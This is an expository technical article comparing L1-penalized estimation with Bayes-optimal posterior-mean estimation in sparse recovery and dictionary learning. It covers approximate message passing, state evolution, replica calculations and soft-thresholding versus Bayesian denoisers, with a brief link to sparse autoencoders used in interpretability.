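# Bayes-optimal and L1-penalized estimators in sparse recovery and dictionary learning

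## The sparse recovery problem and the two estimators

Sparse recovery is the problem of reconstructing a vector whose entries are mostly zero from linear measurements of it. When there are fewer measurements than entries, infinitely many vectors fit the data, and only the knowledge that the true one is sparse can single it out. Dictionary learning is a harder version of the problem in which the measurement matrix is also unknown and must be estimated from many samples.

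The L1 estimator selects a vector that fits the data and has a small sum of absolute values. The posterior mean is the average of all vectors that could have produced the data, weighted by their probability given the data. Computing it requires knowing the distribution from which the true vector was drawn. For large random problems, theorists can calculate when each estimator succeeds, and therefore how much worse the L1 estimator performs than the posterior mean.

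The L1 penalty's drawbacks have gained practical interest through sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger model, usually a language model, as a sparse combination of learned directions. Researchers interpret these directions as concepts that the larger model uses. Many sparse autoencoders use an L1 penalty or a variant of it in training, so it matters whether such a penalty would find the right directions even on ideal data.

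### The linear model

The measurements follow

$$y = Fx + w.$$

Here $x$ is the unknown vector with $N$ entries, $y$ is the vector of $M$ measurements, $F$ is a known $M \times N$ matrix, and $w$ is Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$. The measurement ratio is $\alpha = M/N$, and the system is underdetermined when $\alpha < 1$. The density $\rho$ is the fraction of entries of $x$ that are nonzero. Statisticians often write $p$ for $N$, $n$ for $M$, $\delta = n/p$ for $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon$ for $\rho$.

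The same equation is used in several fields. In compressed sensing, an engineer designs $F$ to record a signal with few measurements. In regression, the columns of $F$ are predictors and $x$ holds their coefficients. In signal processing, the columns are the "atoms" of a dictionary, and $x$ specifies how to combine them to form $y$. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) treats compressed sensing and penalized regression as two traditions with different motivations but common mathematics.

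Exact predictions require a random $F$. In *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing*, Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2012) draw the entries of $F$ independently with mean zero and variance $1/N$, and let $N$ go to infinity while $\alpha$ and $\rho$ stay fixed. In that limit, the other details of the entries' distribution don't matter, so a matrix of random signs behaves like a Gaussian one.

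This regime differs from classical statistics, where the number of unknowns stays fixed while the amount of data grows. With abundant data the posterior is sharply peaked, and *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) points out that it then hardly matters whether one reports the peak or the mean. When $M$ is only comparable to $N$, the posterior can stay broad, and the choice of estimator matters.

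The standard model for $x$ is the Bernoulli-Gaussian prior. Each coefficient independently has the distribution

$$P(x_i) = (1-\rho)\,\delta(x_i) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\,0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\delta$ is a point mass at zero and $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian density. In words, a coefficient is zero with probability $1-\rho$ and otherwise Gaussian. *Complete Dictionary Learning via $\ell^4$-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019) adopts it as a prototype for dictionary learning because a single parameter sets the sparsity. Nobody expects real data to obey it exactly.

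### The L1 estimator

The most direct use of sparsity would be to seek the vector with the fewest non-zero entries that fits the data. That problem is NP-hard in general. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, knew of no way to solve it that did not essentially search through all subsets of the columns of $F$. The L1 estimator replaces the count of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values, which is a convex function. Without noise it solves

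$$\min_x \sum_{i=1}^N |x_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Fx = y.$$

This is basis pursuit, which can be solved as a linear program. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, a reprint of their 1998 article, used it to choose among the many ways of writing a signal in a dictionary with more atoms than the signal has samples. Minimizing the sum of squared coefficients is easier still, but it destroys sparsity. In their example, that method spread a signal consisting of one atom over many atoms.

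With noise an exact fit makes no sense, and the estimator trades misfit against the penalty:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^M \Big(y_\mu - \sum_{i=1}^N F_{\mu i}x_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^N |x_i|.$$

The factor ½ only rescales $\lambda$. This is the LASSO, or "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) defines it as least squares under the constraint $\sum_i |x_i| \le t$, which is equivalent to the penalized form for a suitable $\lambda$. On noiseless data, the LASSO becomes basis pursuit as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

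Tibshirani wanted a compromise between two older methods. Subset selection keeps some predictors and drops the rest, which is easy to interpret, but a small change in the data can change the selection completely. Ridge regression penalizes the squared coefficients and is stable, but it sets none of them to zero. The case of two coefficients shows why the L1 version does produce zeros. The region $|x_1| + |x_2| \le t$ is a square standing on a corner, and the contours of the squared error are ellipses. The solution lies where the growing ellipse first touches the square, often at a corner, where one coefficient is exactly zero. The corresponding region for ridge regression is a disc, which has no corners.

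Compressed sensing later provided guarantees for the L1 estimator. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) and Donoho's *Compressed Sensing* showed that L1 minimization can recover sparse or nearly sparse signals from a modest number of random measurements, about as accurately as if one had known in advance which coefficients were large. Much of the method's appeal is that Candes and Tao's procedure uses neither the size of the signal nor the rate at which its coefficients decay.

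### The posterior mean

The Bayesian route goes back to Bayes and Laplace, and it begins with the posterior distribution, which for the linear model is

$$P(x \mid y) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^N P(x_i)\;\prod_{\mu=1}^M \exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2\Delta}\Big(y_\mu - \sum_{i=1}^N F_{\mu i}x_i\Big)^2\right].$$

The estimate of each coefficient is its average under this distribution, $\hat{x}_i = \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid y]$. No other estimator has a smaller mean squared error, and the proof takes two lines. For any guess $a$ that depends only on the data,

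$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - x_i)^2 \mid y\big] = \big(a - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid y]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x_i \mid y),$$

because the cross term averages to zero. The variance does not depend on $a$, and the square vanishes only at $a = \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid y]$.

The posterior mean's expected squared error is the posterior variance averaged over coefficients and data, called the minimum mean squared error (MMSE). If the prior and noise level in the formula are the true ones, the posterior mean is the Bayes-optimal estimator for squared error. Krzakala and colleagues note that the posterior median would be optimal for mean absolute error.

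The two estimators behave differently in a toy case with one measurement and two unknowns. Let $F = (1 \;\; 2)$ and $y = 2$, without noise, and let the prior have $\rho = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Two vectors with a single non-zero entry fit the data, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Basis pursuit returns $(0, 1)$ because its entries have the smaller sum of absolute values. Under the posterior, the vector is $(0, 1)$ with probability 0.64 and $(2, 0)$ with probability 0.29, and both entries are non-zero with probability 0.07. The posterior mean is about $(0.60, 0.70)$.

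That vector is not sparse, and it is almost certainly not the true one. Yet its expected squared error, summed over the two entries, is 1.07, against 1.52 for the L1 answer. The difference of 0.45 is the squared distance between the two estimates, by the identity above. The L1 answer would have been more useful here to someone who only wanted to know which entry was non-zero, so the ranking of the two estimators applies only to squared error.

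The posterior mean also has a computational drawback. Under the Bernoulli-Gaussian prior, the posterior is a mixture of $2^N$ Gaussians, one for each possible set of non-zero entries (four in the toy case). For large $N$ one has to approximate the mean, usually with approximate message passing (AMP), an iterative algorithm whose accuracy on large random problems theorists can predict.

The Bayes-optimal estimator uses the distribution of the signal, while the L1-penalized estimator uses only the fact that the signal is sparse. When L1 does worse, the cause may be this missing information or the convex penalty itself. These causes call for different remedies, and the gap in error alone is not enough to distinguish them.

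### When the dictionary is also unknown

In dictionary learning there are $P$ measurement vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $Y$, and the model is

$$Y = DX.$$

The dictionary $D$ has $M$ rows and $N$ columns, like $F$, and is the same for all samples. The matrix $X$ has $N$ rows and $P$ columns, and each column is the sparse code of one sample. The sample ratio is $\gamma = P/N$, the number of samples per dictionary column. Both $D$ and $X$ are unknown. When $\alpha < 1$, $X$ alone has more entries than $Y$, and almost any dictionary could reproduce the data exactly with some dense $X$, so only the assumption that $X$ is sparse makes it possible to identify $D$ and $X$.

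Olshausen and Field set the pattern for this kind of learning in 1996 with *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They modelled small patches of photographs as sums of learned basis functions, and minimized the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activity of the coefficients. For each patch, the algorithm first fitted the coefficients with the dictionary held fixed. It then updated the dictionary with a gradient step averaged over many patches. After training on 16-by-16-pixel patches, most of the 192 basis functions were small, oriented, edge-like patterns, similar to those that drive simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

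Olshausen and Field tried three cost functions, the absolute value, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$, and all three gave qualitatively similar results. This suggests that the choice of penalty matters little for photographs, but it is little evidence about problems near the limit of what is recoverable, where the choice can matter most. Photographs also have no true dictionary to check the results against. In a sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they gave particular attention to codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which corresponds to $\alpha < 1$.

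A sparse autoencoder also learns a dictionary by minimizing reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, but it does not solve a separate optimization problem for each sample's code. Instead, an amortized encoder, a fixed function with trained weights, computes the code in one pass.

Even perfect data cannot determine $D$ completely. Let $\Pi$ be a permutation matrix and $\Sigma$ an invertible diagonal matrix. Then

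$$DX = (D\,\Pi\,\Sigma)\,(\Sigma^{-1}\Pi^{\top}X),$$

and the new code is exactly as sparse as the old one. One can therefore reorder the columns of the dictionary, flip their signs or rescale them, and undo the change in the code. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a factorization essentially unique if every other valid one differs from it only in these ways. Fixing the length of the columns removes the freedom of scale but still leaves $2^N N!$ equivalent dictionaries.

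For the L1 estimator, this only means that many minimizers are equally good. The posterior mean, however, is useless unless one removes the ambiguity, because if $D$ and $-D$ are equally probable, their average is zero. Sakata and Kabashima (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning*, therefore restrict the prior. They give every column squared length $M$, require its entries to have a positive sum, and list the columns in descending order of that sum. Their best estimate of a column is its posterior mean, rescaled to squared length $M$. They also write $Y = N^{-1/2}DX$, so that the entries of $Y$ stay of order one as $N$ grows.

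### Three kinds of limit

An estimator can fail because the data contain too little information, the computation is too hard, or the penalty favours the wrong vector. The theory defines a separate boundary for each of these causes.

No estimator can do better than the information limit, however long it runs. For squared error, the exact posterior mean attains this limit by definition, so calculating the MMSE gives the limit.

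Zdeborová and Krzakala describe a pattern common to many large inference problems. No method succeeds below one value of $\alpha$, and efficient methods succeed above a second, larger value. Between the two is the hard phase, where success is possible in principle but computationally much harder. In sparse recovery, the second boundary is based on the performance of AMP with the true prior, so a better algorithm may yet lower it. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, list as an open question whether AMP is the best efficient method or whether the existing proofs of hardness are not tight enough.

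A given penalty has yet another kind of limit. With a known $F$, a computer can find the L1 minimizer, so when L1 fails, it is because the minimizer is not the signal. Krzakala and colleagues built measurement matrices with a special block structure, called seeding matrices, that let message passing come close to the information limit. These matrices do not help L1, because its limitation comes from the norm rather than the search.

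Candes and Tao had drawn a similar line between what is possible and what L1 achieves, using the restricted isometry constant $\delta_S$. This is the smallest number for which

$$\Big|\,\|Fx\|^2 - \|x\|^2\,\Big| \;\le\; \delta_S\,\|x\|^2$$

holds for every vector $x$ with at most $S$ non-zero entries, so a small $\delta_S$ means that $F$ nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors. If $\delta_{2S} < 1$, no two vectors with at most $S$ non-zero entries produce the same measurements, so an exhaustive search would find the right one. For L1 to find it, their theorem asks for more, and $\delta_S + \delta_{2S} + \delta_{3S} < 1/4$ is enough.

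Both conditions, however, are sufficient conditions that cover every sparse vector, including the least favourable, so the gap between them does not measure the performance lost by using L1. Candes and Tao called the numerical bounds that follow from their theorem overly pessimistic, and L1 did far better in their experiments. Measuring the loss requires the exact boundary for a typical signal and a random matrix, which the asymptotic calculations supply.

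The limits are harder to distinguish when the dictionary is unknown. The L1 penalty is convex, but the product $DX$ makes the joint problem nonconvex, so a training run may end far from the best dictionary achievable with that penalty. An amortized encoder adds another possible source of error, because it may fail to output the code that minimizes the objective even when the dictionary is correct.

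## How a large random problem reduces to one noisy coefficient

When $F$ is known, random and large, one scalar problem describes both estimators. Draw a single coefficient $X$ from the prior, add Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$, and estimate $X$ from

$$r = X + \tau Z, \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

A denoiser is a function $\eta$ that estimates $X$ from $r$. As $N$ grows, the error per coefficient in the full problem approaches the error of a suitable denoiser in this scalar problem. The other $N-1$ coefficients affect that error only through $\tau^2$.

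Rangan, Fletcher and Goyal (2009), in *Asymptotic Analysis of MAP Estimation via the Replica Method*, use an idealized case to explain this value. Suppose someone reveals every coefficient except $x_i$. One can then subtract the known part from $y$ and project the rest onto column $i$ of $F$, whose squared length is close to $\alpha$. The result is $x_i$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta/\alpha$. In practice one knows the other coefficients only approximately, with some mean squared error $E$, and their errors act as extra noise. Many small errors with random weights add up to something nearly Gaussian, so the total variance is

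$$\tau^2 = \frac{\Delta + E}{\alpha}.$$

The error $E$ depends in turn on $\tau^2$, so the two have to be solved for together.

### Approximate message passing

AMP solves for them by iteration. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, analyzed the following form, rescaled here to entries of variance $1/N$. It starts from $x^0 = 0$ and repeats

$$z^t = y - Fx^t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, z^{t-1}\,\big\langle \eta_{t-1}'(r^{t-1})\big\rangle,$$

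$$r^t = x^t + \frac{1}{\alpha}F^{\top}z^t, \qquad x^{t+1} = \eta_t(r^t).$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the $N$ coordinates, and the denoiser acts on each coordinate separately. The Onsager term is the last term of the first line and is absent at $t=0$. Without it, $z^t$ would be the ordinary residual, the part of the data that the current estimate leaves unexplained. Each iteration takes little more computation than two multiplications by $F$.

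To see what $r^t$ contains, drop the Onsager term for a moment and substitute $y = Fx + w$:

$$r^t = x + \Big(I - \frac{1}{\alpha}F^{\top}F\Big)(x^t - x) + \frac{1}{\alpha}F^{\top}w.$$

Now pretend that a new, independent $F$ replaces the old one at every step. The entries of the matrix in parentheses then have mean close to zero and, off the diagonal, variance $1/(\alpha N)$. Each coordinate of its product with $x^t - x$ is a sum of $N$ small, nearly independent terms, so it is approximately Gaussian with variance $E_t/\alpha$, where $E_t$ is the mean squared error of $x^t$. The measurement noise contributes another $\Delta/\alpha$. The vector $r^t$ is therefore the true signal plus Gaussian noise, which is the input that the denoiser expects. Its output has an error that one can compute from a one-dimensional average, and this gives the recursion called state evolution:

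$$\tau_t^2 = \frac{\Delta + E_t}{\alpha}, \qquad E_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\eta_t(X + \tau_t Z) - X\big)^2\Big].$$

For the Bernoulli-Gaussian prior it starts at $E_0 = \rho\sigma^2$, the error of guessing zero everywhere.

The recursion is easy to compute for a signal with no sparsity. Suppose every coefficient is Gaussian with variance one, $\alpha = 1/2$, and there is no noise. The best denoiser multiplies $r$ by $1/(1+\tau^2)$ and has error $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$. State evolution then gives the errors $1,\ 2/3,\ 4/7,\ 8/15$ and so on, which converge to $1/2$. This limit is correct because the measurements determine the signal in half of the dimensions and carry no information about the other half.

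In the actual algorithm $F$ stays the same, so $x^t$ depends on it and the argument above breaks down. The trouble comes from a feedback loop. Measurement $\mu$ contributes $F_{\mu i}z_\mu^{t-1}/\alpha$ to the input $r_i^{t-1}$, and this changes the estimate $x_i^t$ by about $\eta'_{t-1}(r_i^{t-1})$ times as much. When $F$ maps the estimates back to a prediction for measurement $\mu$, these changes add up to

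$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,z_\mu^{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^N F_{\mu i}^2\,\eta'_{t-1}(r_i^{t-1}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,z_\mu^{t-1}\big\langle\eta'_{t-1}(r^{t-1})\big\rangle.$$

The prediction thus contains a copy of the measurement's previous residual. Each of the $N$ terms in the sum is tiny, but they add up instead of averaging out. The Onsager term cancels this copy. For soft thresholding, whose derivative is one where the output is nonzero and zero elsewhere, the Onsager term equals the previous residual times the number of nonzero estimates divided by $M$.

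Iterative soft thresholding is the same algorithm without the Onsager term, and Bayati and Montanari note that state evolution fails for it even in the limit of large $N$. With the term, state evolution's predictions are accurate at practical sizes. When Krzakala and colleagues ran Bayes-AMP on signals with 15,000 entries, its error followed state evolution closely at each iteration.

### One equation for both estimators

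L1 and Bayes differ only in the denoiser used in state evolution. Bayes-AMP uses the posterior mean of $X$ given $r$. L1 uses soft thresholding, with a threshold $\theta_t = \kappa\tau_t$ proportional to the current noise level.

The link between AMP and the LASSO is visible at a fixed point, where the iteration no longer changes $x$ or $z$. The first line of AMP then becomes $(1 - \langle\eta'\rangle/\alpha)\,z = y - Fx$. The output of soft thresholding satisfies $r - x = \theta v$, where $v_i$ is the sign of $x_i$ if $x_i \neq 0$ and some number between $-1$ and $1$ otherwise. Combining the two gives

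$$F^{\top}(y - Fx) = \lambda v, \qquad \lambda = \theta\,\big(\alpha - \langle\eta'\rangle\big),$$

which is exactly the condition for $x$ to minimize the LASSO objective with penalty $\lambda$. AMP's threshold is therefore larger than $\lambda/\alpha$, by an amount that depends on how many coefficients are nonzero.

A second paper by Bayati and Montanari, *The LASSO risk for gaussian matrices* (2010), proved that the mean squared error of the LASSO converges to $\alpha\tau_*^2 - \Delta$, where $\tau_*^2$ is the fixed point of state evolution for the matching threshold. When the noise is positive and $\kappa$ is above a minimum value that depends on $\alpha$, this fixed point is unique and state evolution reaches it from any starting point, so AMP cannot get stuck on the way to the L1 solution. With the posterior-mean denoiser, state evolution can have several fixed points.

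In this limit, Bayes-AMP does no worse than the LASSO at any $\lambda$, even when its error stays far above that of the exact posterior mean. The posterior-mean denoiser it uses has the smallest error of all denoisers at any given $\tau^2$, and that error increases with $\tau^2$. If both recursions start from the same $\tau_0^2$, then after one step Bayes-AMP's error is no larger than that of soft thresholding, so its next $\tau^2$ is no larger either. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

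### The replica calculation

State evolution describes an algorithm. To find the error of the exact posterior mean, physicists used the replica method, which they had developed for spin glasses (magnets whose atoms interact in random ways). According to Rangan and colleagues, Tanaka first applied the method to estimation from random linear measurements, for binary signals, and Guo and Verdú extended it to general priors. Krzakala and colleagues use it for sparse signals.

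The calculation starts from the normalizing constant of the posterior, which physicists call the partition function:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \int dx\,\prod_{i=1}^N P(x_i)\prod_{\mu=1}^M \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\Delta}}\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2\Delta}\Big(y_\mu - \sum_{i=1}^N F_{\mu i}x_i\Big)^2\right].$$

Vectors at a given distance from the true signal contribute to this integral in proportion to the posterior weight at that distance. For large $N$, nearly all the weight lies at one distance, which can be found from the free entropy $\Phi = \frac{1}{N}\mathbb{E}\log\mathcal{Z}$, where the expectation is over the matrix, the signal and the noise.

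Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, so the second step rewrites it with powers:

$$\mathbb{E}\log\mathcal{Z} = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{Z}^n - 1}{n}.$$

When $n$ is a positive integer, $\mathcal{Z}^n$ is an integral over $n$ copies $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$ of the unknown vector, all with the same $F$ and $y$. These copies, called replicas, behave like independent samples from one posterior.

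The third step averages over $F$ and $w$ inside the integral. The residuals of the copies are sums of many random terms, so they are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances depend on the copies only through the order parameters

$$m_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^{(a)}, \qquad Q_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(x_i^{(a)}\big)^2, \qquad q_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i^{(a)}x_i^{(b)}.$$

The order parameters measure a copy's overlap with the true signal $x$, its own size, and its overlap with another copy. After the averaging, only copies of the same coefficient interact, which yields a scalar problem. The remaining integral over the order parameters is of an exponential whose exponent is proportional to $N$, so for large $N$ a stationary point of the exponent dominates the integral.

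The fourth step is the replica-symmetric assumption. Since nothing distinguishes one copy from another, one assumes that $m_a = m$, $Q_a = Q$ and $q_{ab} = q$ for all copies. The number $n$ then enters the formula as an ordinary variable, and the fifth step lets it go to zero. The result is an explicit function of $m$, $Q$, $q$ and some auxiliary variables. The mean squared error of the posterior mean is

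$$E = q - 2m + \rho\sigma^2,$$

and the posterior variance is $V = Q - q$. At the stationary points these quantities satisfy the same equations as at the fixed points of state evolution.

Several steps in this derivation lack a justification. It assumes that $n$ is an integer and then sends it to zero, exchanges this limit with the limit of large $N$, and assumes replica symmetry. Replica symmetry fails if the posterior splits into many separated groups of vectors, because two samples from the same group then have a larger overlap than two samples from different groups, and a single number $q$ can't describe both cases. This is called replica symmetry breaking, and the correct calculation has to allow for a range of overlaps.

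### Why the symmetry holds for the Bayes-optimal estimator

With the true prior and noise level, a simple fact rules out this splitting. Given the data, the true signal is itself distributed according to the posterior. The pair formed by the signal and one posterior sample therefore has the same joint distribution as a pair of independent posterior samples. Krzakala and colleagues call the resulting equalities the Nishimori conditions:

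$$m = q, \qquad Q = \rho\sigma^2, \qquad E = V.$$

In a large system, one expects the overlap between a posterior sample and the signal to be nearly constant. By the Nishimori identity, the overlap between two samples must then also be nearly constant, which rules out many separated groups of samples. The equality $E = V$ also means that the posterior variance accurately estimates the error, and it reduces the theory to a single unknown, $E$. With a wrong prior or noise level, $E$ and $V$ can differ, and one has to check replica symmetry separately. Researchers also use the replica method when the dictionary is unknown, with order parameters for both $D$ and $X$.

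### L1 as a limit of zero temperature

The L1 estimator is a minimizer, while the replica method concerns averages. Rangan and colleagues connected the two with a family of artificial posteriors. Write $C(x)$ for the LASSO objective and consider

$$P_u(x \mid y) \;\propto\; e^{-u\,C(x)}.$$

This is the posterior for noise of variance $1/u$ and a prior proportional to $e^{-u\lambda|x_i|}$ for each coefficient. The data still come from the true prior and noise, so the assumed model is deliberately wrong. In physics, $u$ is an inverse temperature. As $u$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the vector with the smallest $C(x)$, and its mean converges to the LASSO solution.

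Guo and Verdú's replica result covers posterior means computed under a wrong prior, so it applies at every finite $u$. Rangan and colleagues let $u$ go to infinity in the resulting equations. The scalar posterior mean then becomes soft thresholding, the noise variance obeys $\tau^2 = (\Delta+E)/\alpha$ as before, and a second equation determines the threshold. These two equations are the fixed-point equations of AMP with soft thresholding.

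The Nishimori identities don't apply to this wrong model, and the derivation requires an additional exchange of the limits in $u$ and $N$. The authors therefore compared their predictions with simulations wherever they could and found them accurate for many common estimators. They advised caution about replica-symmetric predictions for the optimal posterior mean and for penalties that count nonzero coefficients, because nobody can simulate those estimators at large $N$. Bayati and Montanari's theorem has since confirmed the prediction for L1.

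### The potential and its local minima

When state evolution has several fixed points, a further rule must decide which one gives the true Bayes error. The free entropy supplies it. With its sign reversed and a constant removed, the free entropy becomes a potential, which Reeves and Pfister (2019), in *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE*, write in terms of the scalar problem. For noise of variance $\Delta$ it reads

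$$U(\tau^2) = I(X;\,X+\tau Z) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\log\frac{\alpha\tau^2}{\Delta} + \frac{\Delta}{\alpha\tau^2} - 1\right].$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the noisy observation reduces uncertainty about $X$ on average. The lowest value of $U$ is the information per coefficient that the measurements contain about the signal, and the $\tau^2$ at which $U$ is lowest determines the Bayes error.

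The connection with AMP follows from a known identity: the derivative of the mutual information with respect to $s = 1/\tau^2$ is half the minimum mean squared error of the scalar problem, $\mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2)$. Hence

$$\frac{dU}{ds} = \frac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2) + \Delta - \alpha\tau^2\big] = \frac{\alpha}{2}\big[\tau^2_{\text{next}} - \tau^2\big],$$

where $\tau^2_{\text{next}}$ is the value that state evolution produces from $\tau^2$. The stationary points of $U$ are therefore the fixed points of state evolution. Whenever an iteration lowers $\tau^2$, it also moves downhill in $U$.

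Bayes-AMP starts at a large $\tau^2$, with no information about the signal beyond the prior. Because $\mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2)$ increases with $\tau^2$, an iterate above a fixed point stays above it. AMP therefore converges to the minimum with the largest error. If this is the global minimum, AMP attains the Bayes error. If a deeper minimum lies at a smaller $\tau^2$, AMP doesn't reach it, and the problem is in the hard phase.

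Krzakala and colleagues traced how the minima change for $\rho = 0.4$ and very weak noise, $\Delta = 10^{-4}$. With few measurements there is one minimum, at a large error. As $\alpha$ grows, a second, shallower minimum appears at a small error. When this minimum becomes the deeper one, the Bayes error drops suddenly, but AMP's error drops only when the minimum at the large error disappears. Without noise this happens at $\alpha \approx 0.59$. At the higher noise level $\Delta = 10^{-3}$ there is a single minimum for every $\alpha$, so Bayes-AMP is always optimal. AMP stuck at the shallower minimum is like a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point although the crystal is more stable.

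In an example by Reeves and Pfister with 10,000 Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients, $\rho = 0.2$ and a very high signal-to-noise ratio, the theoretical Bayes error drops at about 2,850 measurements, but AMP needs about 3,600. AMP's estimate of its error agreed closely with its actual error, so a user would know that the reconstruction was poor, but not that the same data allowed a much better one.

### What is proved

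Replica predictions often precede proofs by many years. Reeves and Pfister cite the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass, for which Parisi conjectured a formula in 1980 that Talagrand proved in 2006. The gap between prediction and proof was shorter for sparse recovery with a known matrix.

State evolution began in 2009 as a heuristic argument backed by numerical evidence. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) listed its advantages over the replica method: simulations can test its assumptions, and it predicts the performance of an efficient algorithm. Bayati and Montanari then proved it for matrices with independent Gaussian entries, for any denoisers with bounded slopes and any fixed number of iterations as $N$ goes to infinity. *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing* (2011) reports later proofs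 for generalized versions of AMP.

The LASSO theorem also assumes Gaussian entries, positive noise and a positive $\lambda$. It takes $N$ to infinity before the number of iterations, so it guarantees that, for any chosen tolerance, some fixed number of AMP steps comes that close to the LASSO solution when $N$ is large. In simulations, Bayati and Montanari found the formula accurate with only a few hundred variables. They also reported encouraging results on matrices of real gene expression data and hospital records, which the theorem does not cover.

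The replica formula for the Bayes error was harder to prove, because the interesting cases are the ones where the error jumps. Where the error varies continuously with $\alpha$, the analysis of AMP is enough to prove the formula. Reeves and Pfister (2016), in *The Replica-Symmetric Prediction for Compressed Sensing with Gaussian Matrices is Exact*, proved it even when the error jumps, at every $\alpha$ except the jump itself. They assume independent Gaussian matrix entries and independent signal entries with a bounded fourth moment. The prior must also have a single-crossing property, meaning that the predicted error curve crosses the curve of all fixed points at most once. One can check this numerically for a given prior, and they give a mixture of three Gaussians that violates it.

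Reeves and Pfister's proof does not use replicas. It establishes two relations for the true Bayes error $E$ that hold for almost every $\alpha$ as $N$ grows. The first is the fixed-point equation of state evolution, which does not determine $E$ where it has several solutions. The second is that one more measurement adds information $\frac{1}{2}\log(1 + E/\Delta)$ about the signal. The sum of these contributions over all measurements must equal the total information, which is known independently when $\alpha$ is very large. This fixes the location of the jump, since a jump at any other $\alpha$ would give the wrong total.

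Barbier, Dia and colleagues also proved the replica formula in *The Mutual Information in Random Linear Estimation* (2016). *Mutual Information and Optimality of Approximate Message-Passing in Random Linear Estimation* (2017) addresses when AMP attains the Bayes error. Gaussian entries are needed mainly for the proofs, and Bayati and Montanari expected state evolution to hold for other independent entries.

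## Soft thresholding and the posterior mean as denoisers

The L1 estimator and Bayes-AMP differ only in their denoisers, so comparing the denoisers shows where the L1 estimator's extra error comes from. Both denoisers have short formulas.

### Deriving the two formulas

For a single coefficient, the L1 problem is

$$\min_x\; \tfrac12 (r-x)^2 + \theta|x|.$$

If the minimizer is positive, the derivative $x - r + \theta$ vanishes there, so $x = r - \theta$, which requires $r > \theta$. By symmetry, $x = r + \theta$ when $r < -\theta$. When $|r| \le \theta$, moving away from zero in either direction costs at least as much in penalty as it gains in fit, and the minimizer is exactly zero. The result is soft thresholding:

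$$\eta_{\text{soft}}(r) = \mathrm{sign}(r)\,\max(|r| - \theta,\, 0).$$

The proximal map of a penalty $J$ sends $r$ to the minimizer of $\tfrac12(r-x)^2 + J(x)$ over $x$. Soft thresholding is the proximal map of $\theta|x|$.

The posterior mean comes from weighing two explanations of $r$. If the coefficient is zero, $r$ is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$. If it is nonzero, $r$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$. Bayes's rule gives the probability $\pi(r)$ that the coefficient is nonzero, most simply through its odds:

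$$\frac{\pi(r)}{1-\pi(r)} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2 r^2}{2\tau^2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}\right].$$

For a coefficient known to be nonzero, both the prior and the noise are Gaussian, and the best estimate is $r$ times $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$. For a coefficient known to be zero, the best estimate is zero. Averaging the two cases gives

$$\eta_{\text{Bayes}}(r) = \pi(r)\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,r.$$

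Krzakala and colleagues give the same function in closed form and allow the nonzero coefficients to have a nonzero mean. *Rigorous State Evolution Analysis for Approximate Message Passing with Side Information* (2020) uses the same two factors in a problem where the denoiser receives a second noisy copy of each coefficient.

### The two curves in an example

The outputs below are for $\rho = 0.1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$, noise of standard deviation $\tau = 0.3$ and a soft threshold of $1.14\tau = 0.342$.

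| Input $r$ | Probability of nonzero | Posterior mean | Soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.66 |
| 5.0 | 1.00 | 4.59 | 4.66 |

Soft thresholding maps inputs between 0 and 0.342 to zero and subtracts 0.342 from larger ones. The posterior mean is zero only at $r = 0$, but its slope near the origin is just 0.03. It climbs steeply between about 0.7 and 1.3 because the odds that the coefficient is nonzero grow exponentially in $r^2$. Above that range, the coefficient is almost certainly nonzero, and the posterior mean shrinks the input by 8%.

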